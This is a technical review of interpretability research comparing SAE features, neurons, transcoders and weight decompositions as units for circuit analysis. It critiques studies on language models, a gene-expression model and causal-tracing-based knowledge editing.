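If two circuits preserve a behaviour equally well, the one with fewer parts is usually easier to study, as long as people can tell what the parts do. To compare SAE features with neurons, researchers fix a task, rank the parts of each kind by importance, and count how many a circuit of each kind needs. In a 2024 comparison, neuron circuits needed more than ten times as many parts as feature circuits. A 2026 comparison, which used a different kind of neuron and a different score, found little difference in the number of parts.

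### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They scored each feature and error term at each token position with integrated gradients and kept the parts whose average effect was large in either direction. Attribution patching was accurate for most parts but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

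The researchers' main test was subject–verb agreement. Each pair of prompts differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder versions put a phrase or clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They tested each circuit with mean ablation.

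Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, whereas the same procedure applied to neurons required about 1,500 to preserve half of it. Destroying the behaviour required ablating only a few parts of the feature circuit, but hundreds of neurons.

The "neurons" in this comparison were raw dimensions of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. None of these vectors has a privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect the model to store whether a subject is singular or plural along a few of their axes. The feature circuits could also include error terms. An error term in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as one part, so a small circuit can hold a lot of information that nobody has broken down. Marks and colleagues say that error terms can't be fairly compared with neurons.

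The circuits they interpreted were smaller still. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), they raised the threshold until 86 parts remained, few enough to label by hand. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect where the clause begins and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so the explanation covers about a fifth of the behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out this gap.

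### A different neuron and a different score

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. They used the same four agreement tasks, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Their SAEs had eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, and the circuits could again include error terms.

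The main change was to include MLP neurons themselves, meaning the activations inside each MLP block. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP output dimensions. Both kinds of circuit are drawn from the same blocks, since a block's output is its neuron activations multiplied by a fixed matrix. The neuron circuits were smaller even though the model has 3.5 times as many MLP neurons as MLP output dimensions.

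Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the MLP neurons' privileged basis. Consistent with this explanation, importance scores were more uneven among MLP neurons than among output dimensions, so a few neurons could account for more of the effect. The top-scoring neurons were also spread through the network, while the top output dimensions were concentrated in the last two layers.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP, which uses a modified gradient, eliminated this difference. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also improved the circuits of MLP output dimensions and residual stream dimensions. It slightly improved the circuits of SAEs trained on MLP outputs but didn't improve those of SAEs trained on the residual stream.

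MLP neurons and SAE features performed about equally well. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons again beat MLP outputs by a wide margin and came close to SAE features. Using an SAE dictionary four times as wide made little difference on Gemma-2-2B. The ranking also held when the researchers had no counterfactual prompts and scored each part against zero. If anything, the comparison favoured SAEs, because it counted each error term as one part, even though an error term in Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096 numbers.

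Much of the 2024 gap therefore probably came from using raw dimensions as the baseline and from the choice of score. The evidence is indirect because the two studies used different models and SAEs. All of these size comparisons also concern one grammatical task.

The neuron circuits are also less self-contained than "200 neurons" suggests. The test ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working and could still carry information from the subject to the verb. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to get above 80% faithfulness, even with the best of their three methods.

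### What the error terms carry

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from their circuits, performance dropped sharply, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the error terms of attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. A reconstruction error that is a small share of the variance can therefore still affect the output a great deal.

A preliminary study, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked more closely at agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the residual stream's error terms at the last token in all but the final two layers reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, with the error terms still ablated, raised it to around 0.8.

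This suggests that the model needs the information in the error terms to compute those later features. As with other denoising experiments, it doesn't show what the information is. The error terms might contain features that the SAEs missed, or intermediate steps that the model spreads over several layers. Removing them might also give later layers an unnatural input that they can't process. But the error terms must carry some information about the particular prompt, because patching in an error term from the counterfactual prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form.

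No single error term seems to be responsible. Ablating the error terms of a few neighbouring layers usually had a limited effect on faithfulness, but ablating those of eight layers, from about layer 11 to layer 18, cut it to about 0.3.

The study also found a problem with average faithfulness. A circuit of about 1,000 parts averaged 0.83 over all prompts. On many of those prompts the model barely preferred the right verb, so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio was close to zero and the ratio could become very large. On the third of prompts where the model clearly preferred the right verb, the average was 0.53. Even that figure is misleading, since the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

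### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In a circuit of SAE features, the path from one feature to the next still runs through the model's own MLP blocks. Transcoders imitate the blocks themselves, so researchers can trace how one feature activates another. Transcoders may also find better feature directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse sums of known vectors. The transcoder's directions had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to the true vectors than the SAE's did. An ordinary MLP block may not have this structure.

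Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

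Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Swapping every MLP block for its reconstruction gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, which made it fairly hard.

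A local replacement model is a more exact version of the replacement model, built to study a single prompt. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt and adds an error term at every layer and token position. The error terms guarantee that its output on the prompt is identical to the original model's, so the match isn't evidence that the features describe the original model's mechanism.

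Freezing the attention weights and normalisation makes the interactions between features linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of strength $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to the input of $t$. An attribution graph shows the active features, tokens, error terms and outputs, together with these contributions. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the parts and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those to "DAG".

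The graph can't explain anything that depends on how the model computed its attention weights. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word, but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified the correct option.

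### How much of a graph runs through error terms

Error terms in an attribution graph influence other parts, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues measure their role with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the parts' inputs that comes from features and tokens, weighted by each part's influence. (It is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that originates in the prompt rather than in error terms. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence began in error terms. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

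Path length probably explains much of that difference. If 80% of every part's input comes from features and tokens, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

The method fails on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the parts of the graph on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse. Results on smaller open models look better. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although its transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance.

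Neither score measures whether the original model would respond to an intervention as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features in the original model and recording how later features changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. They also applied the same small perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed more over further layers, especially in size. This mismatch was worse with larger dictionaries, even though they reconstruct activations more accurately.

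### Shorter paths can be wrong paths

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's activations perfectly while skipping steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network with a known algorithm. The network has four binary inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes intermediate values for the two XORs, and the second layer combines them.

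The trained transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this transcoder would therefore show the answer coming straight from the inputs, even though cutting the link between the layers stops the real network from producing the answer.

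The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because reusing an early feature adds less to the penalty than activating a new one later on. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the combined length of its output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features with the same outputs have a total length of 2.

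Real models show signs of this. In GPT-2, the same study found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders, the contributions were spread evenly across layers.

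This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in those models, and the two kinds of transcoder for Gemma-2-2B came from different training projects. A reader of the study suggested a stronger test for the toy network, which is to check whether the transcoder's output still matches on inputs other than the 16 used in training. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, that a cross-layer transcoder may hide a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. Shorter paths raise the replacement score whether or not the model really performs the skipped steps, so a higher score is weak evidence that the graph is more faithful to the model.

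### Neurons inside transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons, after setting all weakly active neurons to zero. These graphs did worse than transcoder graphs on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that the study omits the more direct comparison, which is to keep all the neurons and apply the same gradient-based tracing to them.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block of Gemma 3 4B, about 50 per token. Alone, these neurons reproduced the model's predictions poorly. With a trained linear correction to the pruned output, they reproduced the predictions better than transcoders did. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders, so some of what a transcoder learns seems to improve reconstruction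 without affecting the model's predictions. However, the correction was trained partly to match those predictions, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to match MLP outputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features have input and output directions that both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these "neuron features" made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary but 58 to 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

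They argue that neuron features are the only ones with a stable counterpart in the MLP block, partly because other features vary more between training runs. But in their widest dictionary, which has about a million features, 22,000 had a close match in a second training run, and only 10,500 of those were neuron features. The other matched features could include real structure that no single neuron captures.

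### Which parts are easier to read

Even if neurons and features give equally small circuits, features may be preferable because they are easier to understand. In the study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than random features. But those neurons were raw dimensions, so the ratings don't show whether features are also more interpretable than MLP neurons.

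Shabalin and Piotrowski tested MLP neurons directly and found that their strongest activations were about as coherent as those of transcoder features. Across their whole range of activations, though, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. Features were also much better at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers searched for a feature or neuron that detected it. In the text where it was most active, the best feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

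Some neurons can still be interpreted. Arora and colleagues examined automatic labels and examples for the neurons in one of their agreement circuits. One neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another was harder to describe. It activated positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. For a question about a state capital, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful labels. They say a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

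Features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries split concepts even more finely, so even when the individual features are readable, researchers have to group related ones by hand before they can understand a graph.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

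$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Piece $c$ takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. The part of an MLP's output matrix that belongs to one neuron has this same form, with $v_c$ selecting that neuron. VPD can learn pieces in any direction, and it can learn more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

A small auxiliary network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training multiplies the piece by a number anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 is unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. The model's output should stay the same for every permitted combination of multipliers. There are too many combinations to check, so training tries random ones and searches for the ones that change the output most. Penalties keep the number of important pieces low.

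VPD's rule is stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose two pieces add +3 and −3 to the logit difference. Removing both leaves it unchanged, so a circuit could omit both and still pass an ordinary faithfulness test. Removing only one would shift the logit difference by 3, so VPD's rule requires both to count as important. But the rule doesn't guarantee that VPD will find backups. In an OR gate, marking one of the two pieces as important is enough, and the penalties favour marking only one.

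Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces and no remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

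| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

VPD's pieces are only partly robust to deliberate attack. In a search for the most harmful permitted combination of ablations, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The VPD paper argues that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but ablating parts that VPD classifies as unimportant can clearly cause large changes in the model's predictions.

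When all four MLP blocks were replaced, the model predicted text better with VPD than with transcoders that had the same number of active parts. This was partly because VPD is trained to preserve the model's output, while transcoders are trained to match its activations. When the researchers trained both for the same objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although it did better on tests that differed from its training. VPD also did not split concepts ever more finely as more parts became available. When the researchers raised the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

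VPD also applies to attention, where its pieces can span several heads. In the second layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating that query piece greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most others barely changed it. Scoring each head separately would have split this mechanism among them.

It is unclear whether VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to a single weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. It was right 62% of the time for their own method, which ties each piece of the weights to a feature of the activations. VPD improved when they also trained its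 pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the model's final output alone may be too weak a training signal in a deep network. They tested one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their small model together.

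## The same behaviour studied at both levels

To see what a researcher learns from a circuit, it helps to look at behaviours that people have studied through both components and features, since the circuit's size is a poor measure of this. The best known is the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, which researchers call indirect object identification because the missing word names the person who receives the apple.

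### The attention-head circuit

Wang and colleagues worked out the component-level circuit in 2022, and most later work on the task starts from it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, summarise it as 26 attention heads in seven classes. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the main steps are:

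1. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), carry two signals to the last token: which name is the repeated one, and where it stands in the sentence.
3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, attend to the names and copy one of them to the output. The two signals steer their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

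Two negative name movers work against the answer, and eight backup name movers matter mostly when the main ones fail.

This circuit describes a procedure, including the order of its steps and the tokens between which information moves. But each head gets only one score, which can't separate the two signals that pass through the S-inhibition heads. To separate them by patching whole heads, a researcher has to choose a second prompt that changes one signal but not the other.

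### Features built from known variables

Makelov and colleagues separated the signals directly. They described each prompt $p$ by three variables: the right answer (IO), the repeated name (S) and the order of the two names (Pos). They then approximated a head's activation as

$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\mathrm{IO}} + u_{\mathrm{S}} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average over all prompts. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts whose answer is Mary, minus $\bar a$. The vectors for the other values follow the same recipe. This gives a dictionary of features whose meanings are known from the start, which Makelov and colleagues used as a standard for judging SAEs trained on activations in the same circuit.

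They ran three tests on groups of heads that share a role. The first replaces the activations with their reconstructions and checks how much of the normal logit difference of about 3.3 remains. The second keeps only the average and the error term. If the reconstruction contained everything the task needs, this should harm performance as much as mean ablation does. The third edits one variable, for example by subtracting the vector for one name and adding the vector for another, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

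SAEs contained interpretable features for the task whether they were trained on the task's own prompts or on general web text. Edits made with some newer SAE designs, when trained on the task's prompts, were about as effective as those made with the supervised dictionary. The SAEs tended to split what a person would call one concept into many features.

The feature analysis depended heavily on the circuit of heads found in the 2022 study. Makelov and colleagues chose their three variables because that study had found that the circuit uses them, and they found no better set. They also intervened at the groups of heads identified in that study. The features showed what passes through those heads and made it possible to change one signal at a time.

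### One feature for each name

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, repeated part of the head analysis on GPT-2 Small and then trained a new SAE. In the head experiment, Munigety restored one head's output at the last token in a run on a prompt with different names. The three name movers, heads 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), 9.6 and 10.0, restored 1.02, 0.32 and 0.11 of the difference between the two runs. Head 10.7 had an effect of −0.54. The sign is negative because this head is a negative name mover in the 2022 circuit, though Munigety calls it a backup head.

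This recovers only the last step of the known circuit, although Munigety says it recovers the whole circuit. The two prompts in each pair had the names in the same order, so the order signal was the same in both runs and patching it could not change the output.

Munigety trained the SAE on the residual stream in layer 9 at the last token, using 2,000 prompts with 16 names. Every name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and weakly active or inactive when it was the repeated name. Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference, normally about 3.7, by 0.67 on average on prompts whose answer was that feature's name, and had almost no effect on other prompts. When the fifteen most selective features were ablated together, 98% of the model's answers were still correct. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant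 pathways for the task.

The last result is weak evidence of redundancy, because each of the ten most selective features corresponds to a different name. When the answer is "Mary", ablating the Mary feature matters and ablating the other nine has little effect. If ablating each feature lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on prompts for its own name, and those ten names are the answer in 10 of every 16 prompts, ablating all ten should lower the average logit difference by about 0.42. The measured drop was 0.39, which rarely changes an answer when the right name starts 3.7 logits ahead.

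A better test would ablate every feature that represents the same name. Even then, there could be redundancy, because heads in layers 10 and 11 can copy the name from its own token after the ablation in layer 9.

Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. That correlation comes from ten features, and the effects are unstable. Ablating the feature for "Sid" caused a drop of 0.34 logits in this comparison and 0.85 in another experiment with the original sentence pattern.

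The heads and the features responded differently to new prompts. When Munigety reworded the sentence to end with "it was John who handed an apple to", head 9.9 still restored 0.96 of the difference. The name features also stayed strongly active, so they were still good detectors of the name, but they became poorer targets for intervention. The average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89, as measured in this experiment with the original wording, to 0.42.

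With eight new names, the model still answered every prompt correctly, but none of the ten chosen features was the most active for any of these names. Three other features covered all eight, and a single feature responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so its description also applies to untested names. The feature descriptions, however, depended on the 16 names in the SAE's training data.

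### Two studies of a gene model

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of single cells. They treat each gene as a token. Biologists hope that such models have learned which genes regulate which others, and that interpretability methods can extract this knowledge.

Kendiukhov (2026) tested this at the component level in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The study ranked all 324 attention heads of Geneformer by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs. It then ablated the top-ranked heads and measured how well the model's attention still predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses a given gene. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the intact model scored 0.704. It scored 0.703 without the top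 20 heads and 0.701 without the top 50, and neither change was statistically significant.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) then tested SAE features in the same model. Kendiukhov labelled features by comparing the genes on which they were most active with databases of biological processes, and ablated 50 well-labelled features from layer 11, one at a time, to measure the change in the output logits. The average change was 23 times as large at genes that matched the ablated feature's label as at other genes.

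Kendiukhov concludes that feature-level interventions reveal structure that coarser component-level interventions miss, but the two experiments differ in much more than the unit they ablate.

| | Component study | SAE study |
|---|---|---|
| Model and cells | Geneformer, K562 cells (a leukaemia cell line) | The same |
| Parts ablated | Groups of heads, MLP blocks | Single features in layer 11 |
| Selection rule | Attention matches known regulatory pairs | Feature has rich biological labels |
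| Outcome | Prediction of responses to gene suppression | Output logits at labelled genes compared with other genes |

### Whether the finer unit explains the difference

The biggest problem is how the component study measured its outcome. The intact model's score of 0.704 equals the score reported for attention in layer 13, so Kendiukhov apparently measured the outcome at that layer. Ablating anything after that point can't change the score. This would explain why the score stayed exactly the same after ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15. The head ranking probably favoured heads that come too late to affect the score, because attention in the late layers matched the known regulatory pairs best.

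Ablating the MLP block in layer 8, which comes before layer 13, did change the score, by 0.005. (The study's text describes a drop, but the sign in its table suggests a rise.) Ablating 20 random heads lowered the score significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones, but ablating 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn. Component ablations could therefore affect the score, and the ranking may have picked the wrong components.

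The component study also includes a measurement closer to the SAE study's outcome. Replacing the attention of top-ranked heads with uniform attention moved the output logits 23 times as much as doing the same to equally many random heads. (It is a coincidence that this ratio is also 23.) Late heads may move the logits more because they are close to the output. Even so, the interventions clearly affected the logits, but the study includes no test of whether the effect was concentrated on particular genes.

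The SAE study's figure of 23 also overstates how specific a typical feature is. The figure is a ratio of two averages, so a few very specific features can dominate it. The median ratio for individual features was 2.36, and 20 of the 50 features had a ratio of 2 or less. In scGPT the median was 0.98, which means no specificity. Kendiukhov attributes this to the experiment's use of the same artificial activity value for every gene.

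Some of the specificity in Geneformer follows from how the features are labelled. A feature's label comes from the genes on which the feature is most active. Ablating the feature changes the activations only where it is active, so the largest logit changes will tend to occur at those same genes. The experiment would need to compare features with equally concentrated activity to show any specificity beyond this.

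Features also did poorly when the outcome was closer to the one in the component study. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the changed features matched the gene's known targets for only 3 of 48 genes that regulate others. An SAE trained on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5 of 48. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced the effects of features on one another and compared the results with gene-suppression data. The direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

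In these studies, features and components both predicted gene regulation poorly, and intervening on either changed the output logits. The difference between the two results is tied to the choice of outcome at least as closely as to the choice of unit. The evidence doesn't show that component ablation missed structure that feature ablation found.

### Ablating several features at once

Backups could also have hidden the importance of the heads. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated Geneformer features in pairs and triplets and measured the effects on features in the last layer. The effect of ablating a pair was on average 0.74 times the sum of the two separate effects, and the ratio for triplets was 0.59. The joint effect exceeded the sum in 7 of 5,000 cases.

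Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as redundancy that increases with the number of features, and the rarity of larger joint effects as a sign that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But ablating both inputs to an OR gate has a larger effect than the two single ablations combined, while ablating both inputs to an AND gate has half the combined effect of the single ablations. Ratios below 1 are therefore compatible with gates that need several features, and they are not evidence of backups.

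A simpler explanation than either may be that ablating one feature already switches off a later feature, so ablating another can't reduce the later feature's activation any further. The one triplet that mixed features from different biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, about as low as the others. This fits such a general limit better than it fits several features carrying copies of the same information.

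The same study shows a weakness in choosing features by their labels. It traced the effects of all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to test. Of the 20 that affected the largest number of later features, 8 had no biological label, so a study that tested only well-labelled features would miss them.

### One selection rule for heads, neurons and features

A fairer comparison of levels would use the same selection rule and measure the same outcome for every kind of part. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They studied narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story, with characters, a sequence of events and a world in which the events happen. In three language models, they selected every attention head, MLP neuron and SAE feature whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with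 ratings of narrativity.

They then set each selected group to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted 394 human-rated texts not used for selection. The table gives the correlation between a text's narrativity and the increase in prediction loss, with the number of ablated parts in brackets. A high value means that predictions worsened mainly on stories.

| Model | Heads | MLP neurons | SAE features |
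|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.01 (2) | 0.84 (2,534) | 0.83 (695) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 (3) | 0.65 (3,470) | 0.86 (2,529) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 (28) | 0.65 (4,157) | 0.84 (1,211) |

Neurons did as well as features in GPT-2 Small, but features did better in the two larger models. Ablating features also changed what those models wrote the most. On a scale from 1 to 5, it lowered the narrativity of Llama's texts by about 1.25 points, compared with 0.53 for neurons, 0.13 for heads and 0.10 for random heads.

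The groups still differ in size and location. Removing two or three heads is a small intervention compared with removing thousands of features. The neuron group made up 6.9% of all neurons in GPT-2 Small, against about 1% in the larger models, which may be why neurons did about as well as features in GPT-2 Small. The SAEs covered the residual stream after every layer, so subtracting a feature removes a direction whichever components produced it, whereas ablating a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

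The random controls matched each group in number, but not in layer or activation strength. Most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any one text, so ablating random ones does little, which makes the chosen features look more important by comparison. Some of the chosen features also may not represent storytelling. For example, one Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 has the automatic label "punctuation and sentence endings".

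The ranking of the three kinds of part also depended on the outcome measured. When Llama had to choose the right ending for English stories, ablating its 1,211 narrative features lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and ablating its 28 narrative heads lowered it by 2.1. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, ablating the heads lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 4.0 points, while ablating the features lowered it by at most 1.6.

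## Whether locating a part helps to edit or steer the model

If a score correctly identifies the part that produces a behaviour, changing that part should be an effective way to change the behaviour. Researchers have tested this by editing, which alters the model's weights, and by steering. Both are useful in practice, but a change can also work well in a part the model doesn't normally rely on, so success is weaker evidence for the score than it first appears.

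### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which restores a clean state in a damaged run, to argue that early-to-middle MLP blocks recall facts. Based on this result, they built ROME, an editing method that replaces a fact by making a small change to the output matrix of one MLP block. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts which layer is best for editing it.

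They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p^*$ the probability after it, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p},$$

which is 1 for a complete success. Their tracing score was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks.

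At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing score and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the poor result at the last layer. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and added tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations,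 the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where a run of the model carries the information, which can differ from where an edit can override it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer may outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They offer this as a hypothesis and find it surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it. Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works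 better than at other tokens.

ROME succeeds at almost any layer of GPT-J, so its success at the layer chosen by causal tracing is little evidence that tracing found the right layer.

Later results mostly agree, with some exceptions. The traced layer can depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 12, 16 and 20 in three different sentences. These are only a few examples, but they matter because an edit has to change the answer for every wording. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the weak relationship in other models, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead.

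How closely tracing scores match editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Gradient scores and ablation agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault specific to tracing doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream. Editing in Dream worked well over a wider range of layers than any of the three methods identified. Even the 0.98 correlation in LLaDA measures how the two scores vary together across layers, which is easier to predict than the best layer for editing a particular fact.

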